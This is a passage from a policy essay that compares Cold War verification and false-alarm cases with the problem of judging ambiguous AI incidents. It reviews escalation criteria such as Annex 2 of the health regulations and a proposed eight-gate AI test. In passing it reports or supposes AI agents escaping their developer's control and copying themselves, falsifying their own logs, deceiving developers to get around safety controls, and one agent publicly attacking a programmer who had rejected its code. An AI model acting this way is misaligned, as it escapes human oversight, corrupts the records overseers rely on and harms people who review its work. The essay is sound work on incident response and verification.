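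Both sides of the debate over the 1983 war scare have gaps in their case. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) argues that a jamming pod on an aircraft does not prove it carries a nuclear weapon. But Perroots's analysts were struck by a squadron that had left its pods off, and Miles does not discuss the message about "immediate use of nuclear weapons" that appears in the same memo. His article *The War Scare That Wasn't* argues that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached its nuclear phase, when frightened leaders would have been most on guard. But the article also dates that phase to 7–11 November, which would mean the alert lasted into it. The British report dates the whole exercise to 2–11 November, but a letter to the journal *Survival*, reprinted by Unredacted as *War Scare* (2017), disputes those dates, citing an American air force report.

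The archives may also be misleading. Vojtech Mastny, who shares Miles's doubts about the war scare, has noted that East German intelligence shredded many files in 1989 but kept those that made its agents look competent or peace-loving. Calm, accurate reports about NATO would have been likely to survive. In February 1984, a Soviet colonel complained that NATO's exercises had become hard to tell from preparations for war. His article, which the National Security Archive has published, appeared in a confidential military journal, so it was not propaganda for foreigners. But it opened with a quotation from the defence minister and may simply have repeated his position.

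Documents such as the order that put the 4th Air Army on alert, the KGB telegram and the Soviet General Staff's assessments from that week could settle much of this, because they would show what Soviet commanders believed. But they could not show what would have happened if Minter had raised the American alert.

For now, the most plausible account is that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack, while some of their air force prepared for one. If so, Jones and Miles could each be right about a different part of the Soviet state.

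### Why the same alert supported opposite readings

In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained disagreements like this by arguing that people interpret ambiguous evidence in light of what they already believe. He did not consider this irrational, because facts mean little without some theory to connect them. But he warned against overlooking that evidence which fits one's own theory may fit another equally well.

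In the 1984 estimate, for example, analysts thought that Moscow was posturing. They would expect a government that wanted to look tough to order a limited alert, but a frightened government that did not want to provoke an attack might also order one. To tell the two apart, the analysts needed to say beforehand what a frightened Soviet Union would do differently. The board pointed out that they had never done so.

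Jervis also observed that governments see their rivals as more unified than those rivals are. The estimate inferred what "Moscow" thought from the behaviour of some air units, as if one mind had directed everything. Jervis thought, too, that people who mean no harm find it hard to believe that others see them as a threat. Perroots wrote that decision-makers struggled to imagine a serious reaction to "such a 'benign' exercise". Soviet officers had reason to be more suspicious, since their own country had used exercises as cover for invading Czechoslovakia in 1968.

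In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argued that a government that misjudges a rival's intentions can adopt the opposite of the policy it needs. It should show strength to an aggressor, but showing strength to a frightened rival makes that rival more dangerous. The two kinds of rival can look almost identical from outside.

### AI projects that look like preparations for attack

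Suppose Country A discovers escaped AI agents in its networks. It recalls officials in the middle of the night, disconnects its power grid from foreign networks and shuts down its largest data centres. These are sensible emergency measures, but Country B might also expect Country A to take them just before launching a cyberattack, so that it could withstand retaliation.

A safety test can look just as threatening. To find out whether its agents could damage a power grid, a laboratory has to let them practise on a copy of one. A foreign intelligence service that saw only the practice could reasonably call it a rehearsal for an attack. If the copy resembles Country B's grid, telling Country B that the purpose was safety will do little to reassure it.

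Training runs may be the hardest to judge, and one proposal for deterrence depends on judging them correctly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It argues that if a state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, its rivals will sabotage the project. The rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training run and go as far as bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat to discourage such bids because every state knows about it.

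The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side avoids a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate. But Soviet leaders could wait for explosions on their territory before retaliating. A state that wants to stop a rival's bid for AI dominance has to act before the bid succeeds, while the evidence is still ambiguous, such as a large building that uses a lot of electricity.

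Suppose that one large training run in 50 is a bid for dominance, and that a government will sabotage a run only if it is at least 40% sure that the run is such a bid. The odds must then rise from 1:49 to at least 2:3, so a sign that justifies sabotage must be at least about 33 times as common in bids for dominance as in ordinary runs. Chip purchases, power use and engineers working late are too weak as evidence, because every company training a large model would show them. Evidence that soldiers had taken over the laboratory might be strong enough.

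The threat of sabotage could also create misleading signs. A company that fears an attack on its data centre will hide and guard it and tell outsiders less about it, and its rivals may read the secrecy as proof of a bid for AI dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors recognise that states could misjudge each other, and they recommend making the escalation steps clear in advance and using AI to help with inspections. Inspections would address the problem more directly, but a state would have to admit inspectors before it came under suspicion.

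Some easier measures have precedents from 1983. Country A could announce large tests beforehand, although Country B would have to consider whether the announcement was honest. By March 1984, some American officials had suggested announcing future nuclear exercises in this way. Country A could also avoid dates that would make Country B's behaviour harder to interpret. Perroots suggested moving Able Archer away from the Soviet holiday on 7 November, because the overlap made Soviet behaviour impossible to interpret.

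Country B could improve its own checklist by recording, next to each sign of a hostile AI project, how often the same sign appears in ordinary commercial work. It could collect most of those figures in a quiet year by watching its own companies.

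## Pooling evidence between rival states

The quickest way for Country B to find out whether the agents in its grid came from a safety test would be to ask Country A and look at its records. But Country A would gain from distorting its answer, and it may want to keep its records closed even if they would clear it of blame. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, tried several ways around this problem, with mixed results.

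### Why a rival's word is worth so little

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why states fight even though war is so costly that there should nearly always be a settlement both sides prefer. Suppose two states are bargaining over $100. Each could instead go to war at a cost of $20, with an even chance of winning everything. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20, or $30, to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if both are certain of winning, each thinks war is worth $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both.

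Fearon argues that two fully rational governments with the same information would make the same estimate, so when they disagree, it must be because each knows things the other does not. He allows that real analysts can read the same facts differently because the world is complicated. Both governments would gain from pooling what they know, but they fail to do so because each also wants a better bargain and so has reason to exaggerate its strength or hide its plans.

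In Fearon's model, a statement that a state can make without risk or sacrifice has no effect on what its rival demands. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan knew that its army was better than the Russians thought, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced this.

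If Country A says "It was only a test", Country B learns little, because Country A would say so whether or not it was true. Country B would learn more if Country A did something that an innocent government would do much more readily than a guilty one, such as letting Country B's engineers choose which logs to read.

Even with shared evidence, rival states may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain, which is Fearon's other explanation for war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats this as the greater danger as one state approaches superintelligence. If Country B fears what Country A will do with its AI systems next year, an honest account of last week's accident will not reassure B much.

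### A private commission with no judge

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to tell the other at once about any accident or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Each also promised to warn the other if its missile-warning system detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of war. The agreement required only notification and left the recipient to decide what a message meant. It was in force during the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, but each government resolved its alarms alone.

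The two governments went further in December 1972, when they set up the Standing Consultative Commission. Its main job was to oversee the SALT I agreements of that year, which limited missile defences and long-range missiles. Its charter covered both breaches and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". Each side sent a commissioner and advisers, and neither could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. The American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, argued in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that this secrecy had made the exchanges candid, though he admitted that it went against the American preference for openness.

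In 1973 American intelligence found the Soviet Union building extra silos of a new design at several missile sites. If these were missile launchers, they violated the 1972 SALT I Interim Agreement. The Soviets said they were protected launch-control posts. The Americans kept watching the sites and discussing the matter, and in early 1977 they closed the matter because their own intelligence supported the Soviet explanation. The exchange gave the Americans a specific claim to check, but checking it took about four years.

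Other disputes ended without any agreement about what had happened. The Americans suspected the Soviets of testing an air-defence radar against ballistic missiles, which might have been a step towards a forbidden missile defence. The Soviets denied it, and the activity stopped soon afterwards. The Soviets complained about the large shelters the Americans put over missile silos during building work. The Americans insisted that the shelters only kept out the weather, but in 1977 they reduced the shelters' size by almost half, which still did not satisfy the Soviets.

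These cases weaken the claim that states must first agree on the danger, because a government can stop doing what alarms its rival without accepting the rival's interpretation of it. However, the accounts come mainly from the Carter administration, which was asking the Senate to approve a second treaty and had good reason to say the commission worked.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The commission did worse with a radar that the Americans spotted in the early 1980s near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty on missile defences required each side to build its large early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outward, so that they could not guide interceptors across the whole country. The Krasnoyarsk radar was far inland. According to *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019), the Soviets had chosen the site for convenience.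 They claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

The United States raised the matter in the commission in 1983. Soviet officials replied by complaining about new American radars in Greenland and at Fylingdales in England. Podvig and Woolf see some technical merit in the complaint, and Stefanovich (2020), in a reply to their paper, thinks it deserved a more detailed analysis. In 1987 the Soviets let three members of the US Congress visit Krasnoyarsk. The visitors found that the radar broke the rules on location and direction but largely agreed that it would be no good for directing a missile defence. They also doubted it would be much use for tracking objects in space, and Soviet representatives eventually had to concede this in the commission.

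By then the two sides largely agreed on what the radar could do, but the Soviet Union still denied the violation. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* quotes Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, who thought the commission was suited to technical ambiguities but that "the problem is violations". The dispute ended in September 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush and agreed to dismantle the radar. Gorbachev wanted a new treaty on strategic weapons, and American officials had reportedly warned that the Senate was unlikely to approve one while the radar stood.

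A potentially more serious problem than the Krasnoyarsk radar was settled much more easily, because in 2007 the American and Russian governments both wanted to avoid a quarrel. That year Russia tested an existing missile with several warheads instead of one and declared it a new type, the RS-24. The START treaty did not allow extra warheads on an existing type, and a new type had to look different, which the RS-24 did not. American and Russian officials on the treaty's commission agreed that Russia would attach a red-painted box to the missile's container. This let Russia deploy hundreds more warheads than it otherwise could have, whereas the radar had doubtful military value.

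The opposite happened in the dispute over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. In 2013 the United States began accusing Russia of breaking the treaty that banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It did not name the missile until late 2017 or describe the violation publicly until November 2018. It shared its evidence with some NATO allies but never released it to Russia, presumably to protect its intelligence methods. The treaty ended in August 2019. Podvig and Woolf point out that, unlike at Krasnoyarsk, the two governments never agreed on the underlying facts. They also doubt that either government was in a position to defend the treaty by then, so better evidence might not have saved it.

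### A notice that did not reach the radar crews

On 21 December 1994, Norway's foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo about three scientific rockets that would fly from the island of Andøya between 15 January and 10 February. It gave the areas where each stage should fall, identified one rocket as a four-stage Black Brant XII, and said no reply was necessary.

The Black Brant flew on 25 January, and Russia's warning system showed what looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine. A single Trident exploding at high altitude could have blinded Russian radars before a larger attack. Russian officers worked out within minutes that the rocket was heading away from Russia. According to EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, nobody had passed the notice on to the radar technicians. Alternatively, officers may have received it but not realised that this rocket was much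 bigger than the 600 or more that had flown from Andøya before.

Accounts of the danger differ widely. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000) reports that President Boris Yeltsin came within eight minutes of launching a counterattack. Podvig doubts that the alarm even reached Yeltsin. In Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), he rates the incident's seriousness at perhaps 3 out of 10. Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, but Podvig finds it plausible that officials staged the scene the next day. A Russian newspaper suggested at the time that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of Russia's strength, which would be the kind of exaggeration Fearon predicts.

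Norway had been honest and had given five weeks' notice. It could have improved the notice by pointing out that the rocket was unusually large and by asking for a reply from the warning centre itself, since an acknowledgement from an embassy would only have shown that the embassy had the letter.

### Watching the same screen

At the end of 1999, many people worried that computers would mistake the year 2000 for 1900, which might make a warning system report missiles that did not exist. Russian and American officers sat together for about two weeks at an air force base in Colorado to guard against such false alarms. Each shift had three officers from each country and two American military translators. If a launch appeared, the officers would consult each other and call Moscow over a dedicated line.

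The data came only from NORAD. Russia would not contribute electronic data from its own sensors, although it could pass on information by telephone. Some analysts thought it did not want the Americans to see how far its system had decayed. Even with one side supplying everything, the two governments had found it hard to agree on what to reveal. They settled on seven facts about each launch:

- the time and place of launch, and the direction
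- the time and place of impact
- the type of booster, and whether there was one missile or several

Political tensions nearly prevented the experiment. Russia pulled out in March 1999, when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, and agreed to return only after months of American urging, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* (2000). Russia also dropped an earlier proposal to put American officers in Moscow at the same time.

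The officers saw no false alarm, but they apparently saw Russian troops fire three short-range Scud missiles into Chechnya, even though the centre was meant to cover only missiles with a range of 500 kilometres or more. This was a small sign that the American data was genuine, since Moscow knew what its own army had fired. It is weak evidence of whether Moscow would have believed American data showing no launch while its own radars showed an attack.

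### The centre that never opened

Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed in June 2000 to build a permanent version in Moscow, the Joint Data Exchange Center. This time, both countries would supply data. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000), each would send processed information on missile and space launches, as close to real time as possible, without identifying the satellite or radar it came from. An American and a Russian would run the centre with equal rights. A joint commission would supervise them, and any dispute it could not settle within 30 days would go to the two governments.

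The centre was due to start work a year later. The negotiators had settled details as small as the language of the signs on its outer wall, but not who would pay taxes on the equipment or who would be liable for damage. The memorandum forbade most construction until the liability agreements were in force. Resolving ambiguous alarms was one of the main reasons for having a centre, but the memorandum left the commission to work out a procedure for doing so.

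The centre never opened. In a 2001 report that Fox News (2015) later republished, a Pentagon official, Philip Jamison, explained the delay. Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on what it brought in and to accept liability for the construction, but the Americans feared that agreeing would set a precedent for other projects. The change of president in Washington had also slowed the project.

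The official reasons are rather petty for a project meant to prevent accidental nuclear war, which suggests that neither government wanted it very badly. Geoffrey Forden, who co-wrote the study of Petrov's alarm, thought it would fail even if it opened, because Moscow would not rely on American information when relations were tense. He wanted the United States to help repair Russia's warning system instead. His objection is strongest where one side supplies all the data, as in Colorado. With two sets of sensors, each side could have compared the other's reports with its own, although a state planning an attack could still have falsified what it sent.

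### Giving every state the same data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has a monitoring system with stations around the world. Some detect vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive material. An organisation in Vienna collects the data and makes it available to every member state, together with lists of the events it has located. The treaty leaves it to each state, rather than the organisation, to judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

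In August 1997, seismic stations recorded a small event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has a nuclear test site. American officials suspected a nuclear test, partly because they had seen activity at the site. Russia denied it. Seismologists outside government also had access to recordings, and they placed the event under the Kara Sea, roughly 130 kilometres from the test site. By November the American government had accepted that the event was not a nuclear explosion.

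Shared data worked less well in February 2026, when the United States accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test in June 2020. China denied it. Robert Floyd, the head of the monitoring organisation, said its system had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged explosion. But the system can reliably detect only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. A smaller one might leave no trace, or one too faint to identify, so the lack of a detection did not disprove the accusation.

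The treaty would also allow inspectors to visit a suspicious site, but only once it enters into force, which requires ratification by several more states, including the United States and China. States can ask each other for an explanation as well. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) considers the risks of making such requests formally and how to reduce them.

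### Designs that could carry over to AI

| Arrangement | What states shared | Who judged | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 agreement | Warnings of accidents and unidentified objects | The recipient | Each side still resolved its false alarms alone |
| Standing Consultative Commission | Private explanations | Each government | Yes for the silos, no for Krasnoyarsk |
| Norway's notice, 1994 | Dates, rocket types, impact areas | Russian officers | No, it did not reach the radar crews |
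| Colorado centre, 1999–2000 | Seven facts per launch, from American sensors | Officers together, then each capital | It ran smoothly, but had no false alarm to resolve |
| Joint Data Exchange Center | Launch data from both sides | Two joint heads, then the governments | It never opened |
| Test-ban monitoring | The same data for all members | Each government | Yes for the Kara Sea, no for the 2020 allegation |

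The test-ban system would be the hardest to copy. Shock waves from an explosion cross borders whether or not the state responsible cooperates, but an AI agent's logs stay on a company's servers. Governments could pool records of the traffic that agents send abroad. Those records might show where an intrusion came from, but not why it happened.

The company has its own reasons to keep the logs private, since they might reveal its training methods or an unfixed flaw in widely used software. An examiner with access to the model itself might copy its weights, the numbers produced by training, which would let someone else run the model.

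Secrecy of this kind also makes a refusal hard to interpret. Suppose Country B thinks there is a 30% chance that the intrusion was deliberate, and asks to examine the logs. Country A would agree 10% of the time if it were guilty, hoping nobody finds anything, and only 20% of the time if it were innocent, because the logs contain so many commercial secrets. If Country A refuses, Country B's suspicion rises only from 30% to about 33%.

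Now suppose the examination protects those secrets, so that an innocent Country A would agree to it 80% of the time. A refusal would then raise Country B's suspicion to about 66%, and agreement would lower it to about 5% before anyone had read a log. These numbers are invented, but they show why Country B should want the laboratory's secrets to be well protected.

Neutral examiners could provide that protection by reading the full records but reporting only the answers to a few questions that both governments had agreed on, much as the officers in Colorado shared seven facts about a launch. For an AI event, the questions might be who was running the agents, whether the agents were taking a test, which outside systems they reached, what credentials they took, and whether any copies were still running.

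The difficulty is finding examiners both governments trust. Country B is unlikely to accept an investigation that a laboratory in Country A can limit and edit, as OpenAI could with METR's investigation. Each government could instead name one examiner, and those two could choose a third. All three would still depend on the laboratory's staff to explain its systems.

If Country A will not admit examiners, it could release redacted logs, but Country B would have to trust whoever decided what to remove. The laboratory could make the redactions easier to trust by publishing a cryptographic hash of the full logs on the first day. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file changes the code. A trusted person could later confirm that the full logs match the hash, then check that the redactions hid only what the governments had agreed to hide. The logs could still have been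 inaccurate when they were hashed, since agents can falsify them, as some did in July.

The victim's records are therefore a useful check. Stolen credentials that appear in both sets of records would link them, as in the July case. The laboratory and the power company could compare credentials by exchanging hashes, so neither would have to reveal a working password. This is safe only if the credentials are long and random, because anyone can guess a short password and check it against the hash.

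Replaying the event would help the two governments determine its cause. They would agree on a copy of the model and of the test, and their experts would run it on isolated computers to see whether the agents broke out again. One run would prove little, since models do not behave the same way every time. If agents break out in 1% of runs, there is a 60% chance of seeing no breakouts in 50 replays. About 300 replays are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

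A replay could also wrongly clear the model if its instructions or software differed from the original ones, as OpenAI's experiments after the July attack suggest. An event involving hundreds of agents working together would be expensive to repeat even once. Real faults can also be hard to reproduce, as with the American missile alarms of 1979 and 1980. Failing to reproduce the intrusion would therefore be weak evidence against a test having caused it, though reproducing it would be good evidence that a test could have.

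The Standing Consultative Commission, with its permanent technical staff and private proceedings, is the best model for the talks. A new body based on it would have to work much faster, since Country B cannot wait four years to learn what is in its grid. The planned US-Chinese incident channel could carry the initial warning if it reaches the engineers who monitor the networks.

Governments should also settle administrative questions early, starting with who compensates the laboratory if an examiner leaks its model weights. The 2000 memorandum left liability for later, and the building in Moscow could not be built without an agreement on it.

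## Writing criteria that different assessors apply alike

Country A and Country B could disagree about whether an intrusion is serious enough to raise with other governments, even if both have the laboratory's logs. Escalation criteria are written tests for deciding whether an incident goes to a higher or international level. They are useful only if officials who apply them to the same facts usually reach the same answer. Health officials have had such a test since 2007, and researchers have measured how consistently they use it.

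### The test for health events

The test is in Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (IHR), and it starts with a short list of diseases. A state must report even one case of smallpox, SARS, polio from the wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype, whatever the circumstances. For any other event, officials answer four questions, which *Global Public Health Security* sets out:

- Does the event seriously affect public health?
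- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a real danger that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a real danger that countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the state must report the event. Officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event and then 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO), according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations*. The WHO's Director-General later decides whether the reported event is an emergency.

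### How consistently officials applied it

For *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011), Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues asked officials in 193 countries to apply Annex 2 to the same ten fictitious events. Officials from 142 countries (74%) replied. Seven public health experts also judged the events, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if at least five of the seven gave it.

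For six of the events, between 76% and 91% of the officials thought their country should notify the WHO. These included drinking water heavily contaminated with arsenic and a SARS-like pneumonia that was killing health workers. On the other four, only 54% to 60% gave the most common answer. One of these was a moderate rise in dengue cases. Officials disagreed about whether it was serious, and Annex 2 gives no figure for how large a rise has to be to count as serious. Another was a local outbreak of bacteria that resisted every antibiotic. Most officials thought it was serious, but they disagreed about whether it was unexpected, since resistance had been growing for years.

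The median agreement across all ten events was 78%, but two countries would agree with each other less often than that. If 78% of officials would report an event and 22% would not, two officials picked at random agree with a probability of 0.78² + 0.22², or about 66%. At 55%, the median for the four contested events, they agree about half the time, as they would if each decided by tossing a coin.

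The officials were much better at recognising events that needed a report than at recognising events that did not. A typical official identified four of the five events that the experts would have reported, but correctly left out only two of the four that the experts would not. Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) found a similar pattern in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*. Annex 2 caught 95.6% of the events that deserved a report but correctly excluded only 38% of those that did not, and only 35.5% of the events it flagged deserved a report. Edelstein and colleagues consider this acceptable while the WHO receives few reports. It would be much less acceptable if officials applied Annex 2 to every minor event. If only one event in 100 deserved a report, about 98% of the reports would be unnecessary.

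Most of the difficulty was in answering the questions. The rule about two yes answers is simple, yet 64% of the countries broke it at least once. If they had all followed it strictly, they would have matched the experts less well, because they answered yes too readily and then used their own judgement to hold some reports back. The question about international spread accounted for five of the ten sharpest disagreements over individual questions. At least 9% of the officials failed to mark a case of wild polio as reportable even though it was on the list of diseases, but the survey may have confused them by making them answer the four questions for it anyway.

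Officials agreed with the experts more if they used Annex 2 more often or came from richer countries, but these two factors explained only 15% of the differences in officials' scores.

The study was also a paper exercise, so no country had anything to lose by reporting. A WHO audit had found that, in practice, the national offices were not yet a major source of early information. Haustein and colleagues suspected that this was due more to weak surveillance and political and economic pressure than to the test itself. Rivals judging a real AI incident would probably agree less often than these officials did.

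### Eight questions about an AI incident

Francesca Gomez and her colleagues propose a comparable test for AI in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. Assessors put an incident through a series of gates, then escalate it for an international response, issue an alert or discard it.

| Gate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a cause? | If not, discard. If the evidence is poor, keep the incident and investigate |
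| 2 | Is the AI system in scope? | If not, discard |
| 3 | Has it met an immediate trigger? | If so, escalate |
| 4 | Is it part of a pattern? | If so, assess the related incidents together |
| 5 | Is the harm severe or catastrophic? | If so, escalate |
| 6 | Does containing or responding to its spread require other countries? | If so, escalate |
| 7 | Does permanent harm in one country affect others? | If so, escalate |
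| 8 | Was it a near miss that could happen elsewhere? | If so, alert. If not, discard |

The immediate triggers are the three mentioned earlier: help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen model weights and loss of control. Severity runs from 1 to 5, and an incident must score at least 4 in one category of harm to escalate at gate 5. At gate 6, confirmed harm in two countries is enough, even if the harm is slight.

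Gomez and colleagues chose their eight criteria from 27 candidates. They left out intent because officials can rarely establish it when an incident is first reported, and because Annex 2 applies whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Leaving out intent would help in the invented case, where Country A thinks the intrusion was a test and Country B suspects it was ordered. They could agree to escalate the incident without settling that question, though they would still need to settle it before choosing a remedy.

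### What happened to ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues then walked ten real or alleged incidents through the gates.

| Incident | Deciding gate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries | 5 | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children | 6 | Escalate |
| A platform for AI agents left 1.5 million access tokens exposed | 8 | Alert |
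| Chatbots contributed to psychological harm in many countries | 6 | Escalate |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | 8 | Alert |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | 1 | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to choose targets in Gaza | 2 | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later attacked a Canadian school | 1 | Discard |
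| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated news | 5 | Escalate |
| A Russian network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | 5 | Escalate |

The ricin case ended at the first gate because there was no public evidence that the accused had used an AI tool. He was also a qualified doctor who already knew some toxicology. The case would have escalated immediately if his chat history had shown that an AI system gave him expert help, but the Indian authorities and OpenAI held that history, so an outside assessor could not check it. Discarding the case may also have been wrong under the framework's own rules, because an incident with unclear AI involvement is supposed to stay open while someone investigates. Gomez and colleagues themselves wonder whether the gate needs a "hold for investigation" status for suspected weapons cases.

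In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun researched a volunteer programmer who helps maintain a widely used piece of software, and published a blog post accusing him of bias. The case did not meet the loss-of-control trigger because the agent had stayed within its intended computing environment and the assessors judged that the developer could still intervene. The harm was to one person's reputation, so it scored 2 or 3 for severity. The case still produced an alert because agents that retaliate against the people who check their work could do severe harm if there were many of them.

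But nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on. The trigger applies if the developer lacks a "confirmed ability" to intervene, and probably nobody could have confirmed that ability for an unknown model. A second assessor could reasonably have escalated the case.

Gomez and colleagues ran the test themselves and did not measure whether other people would reach the same verdicts, so the framework has no figure to compare with the 78% for Annex 2. They acknowledge that different assessors might judge some incidents differently, and suggest testing this through exercises with several organisations.

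The paper already shows some signs that assessors would apply its criteria differently. Its written criterion for scope excludes no domains, not even military ones, yet its walkthrough discards the Israeli case because it was military. The paper also gives the Grok images a combined severity of 3 in one place and 4 to 5 in another. The verdict on the images was the same either way, because the harm had crossed borders. Still, if one team can score the same incident differently within one paper, officials from two states that distrust each other would surely disagree more.

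### What existing rules count as an incident

Under the EU AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights

According to Zhang and colleagues, the EU's code of practice also gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

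California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), developers must report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or a loss of control, if it results in death or bodily injury. For stolen weights, Gomez and colleagues in some places add property damage to that condition. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The only trigger that does not require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, and only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act gives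 them 72 hours to report safety incidents.

Alongside its national emergency plan, China has had guidelines for responding to AI incidents since September 2025. They come from TC260, a national standards committee, and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, instead sets "yellow lines" and "red lines" based on what a model is capable of, so a model can cross them before any incident occurs.

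California's and China's rules are most alike for the worst disasters. Zhang and colleagues describe an AI catastrophe as one with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which they consider consistent with both SB 53 and the top tier of China's relief plan for natural disasters. But governments need a shared threshold mainly for smaller and more ambiguous events, where the rules differ most, because they would hardly need one to recognise an event of that size.

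Gomez and colleagues find four design faults in such rules. Most triggers require confirmed harm. Assessors look at incidents one at a time, so they can miss a pattern. Some thresholds are legal concepts that nobody can test quickly. And rules designed for single events do not suit continuous harms.

Criteria that rely on legal concepts are hard for engineers to apply. Under the EU's clause on fundamental rights, an engineer would have to know every relevant obligation and decide what breaches it, perhaps in the middle of the night. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on measurable substitutes for these concepts. The dengue case suggests that this would help, because officials had no number to go by. But a numerical threshold excludes serious incidents that fall just below it. For example, an incident that seriously injures 50 people and destroys $900 million of property is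 not catastrophic under SB 53.

To catch patterns, the framework groups incidents that have a common cause and happen close together. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 days for a similar use or group of users, and 90 days for similar behaviour in different models. Seven intrusions spread over a year at the power company in Country B would be about 52 days apart. They would fall outside the 30-day window if they all came through the same faulty software, but could count as a pattern if they had only a loose resemblance. An assessor could still group the technical failures by finding a looser link between them, but another might not look for one. Gomez and colleagues admit that they have no way to reopen a window when new evidence connects older incidents.

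### When confirmed harm comes too late

Suppose the agents in Country B's grid really have escaped their developer's control, but the power is still on and nobody is hurt. California's SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable only after it has killed or injured someone, so the laboratory may have nothing to report under that law until there is a blackout, unless the agents have also deceived it in a sufficiently dangerous way. The EU AI Act's clause on infrastructure requires a serious and irreversible disruption, and there has been none. The EU's code might cover the intrusion as a serious cybersecurity breach, but the laboratory's lawyers could argue about what "serious" means.

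Suppose one copy escapes and the number of escaped copies doubles every two days. On day 2, governments have two copies to find. If the first injury happens on day 20, they have 1,024, possibly in a dozen countries. By then, no single company can end the incident by switching off its own servers.

The laboratory might not learn about the injury either. It can tell that its agents have escaped or that someone has stolen a model's weights, but it usually cannot see what happens afterwards. The hospital that treats the injury has no reason to connect it to a laboratory abroad. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that a trigger should therefore depend on something the responsible party can observe. A loss of control meets that condition better than an injury does, provided the laboratory is willing to admit it.

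Gomez and colleagues also want assessors to estimate how much of the harm would be permanent, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Early on, assessors would use the highest value that the evidence allows. A system that nobody can regain control of would score 1, because people need control of it to repair the harm. This reasoning comes from environmental economics, where Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping a choice open has value when a mistake would be permanent and better information may arrive later.

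The weakness of this rule is that the worst case for an ambiguous event is nearly always terrible. Country B would say the evidence allows for dormant copies in every substation, and Country A would say it does not. If assessors treat an event as more serious whenever they are in doubt, they will also escalate many harmless incidents, as officials do with Annex 2. That is tolerable if escalating only means that governments start talking within a day, but much less so if it means shutting down data centres, for which many governments would set a far higher threshold.

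### Harms with no single event to report

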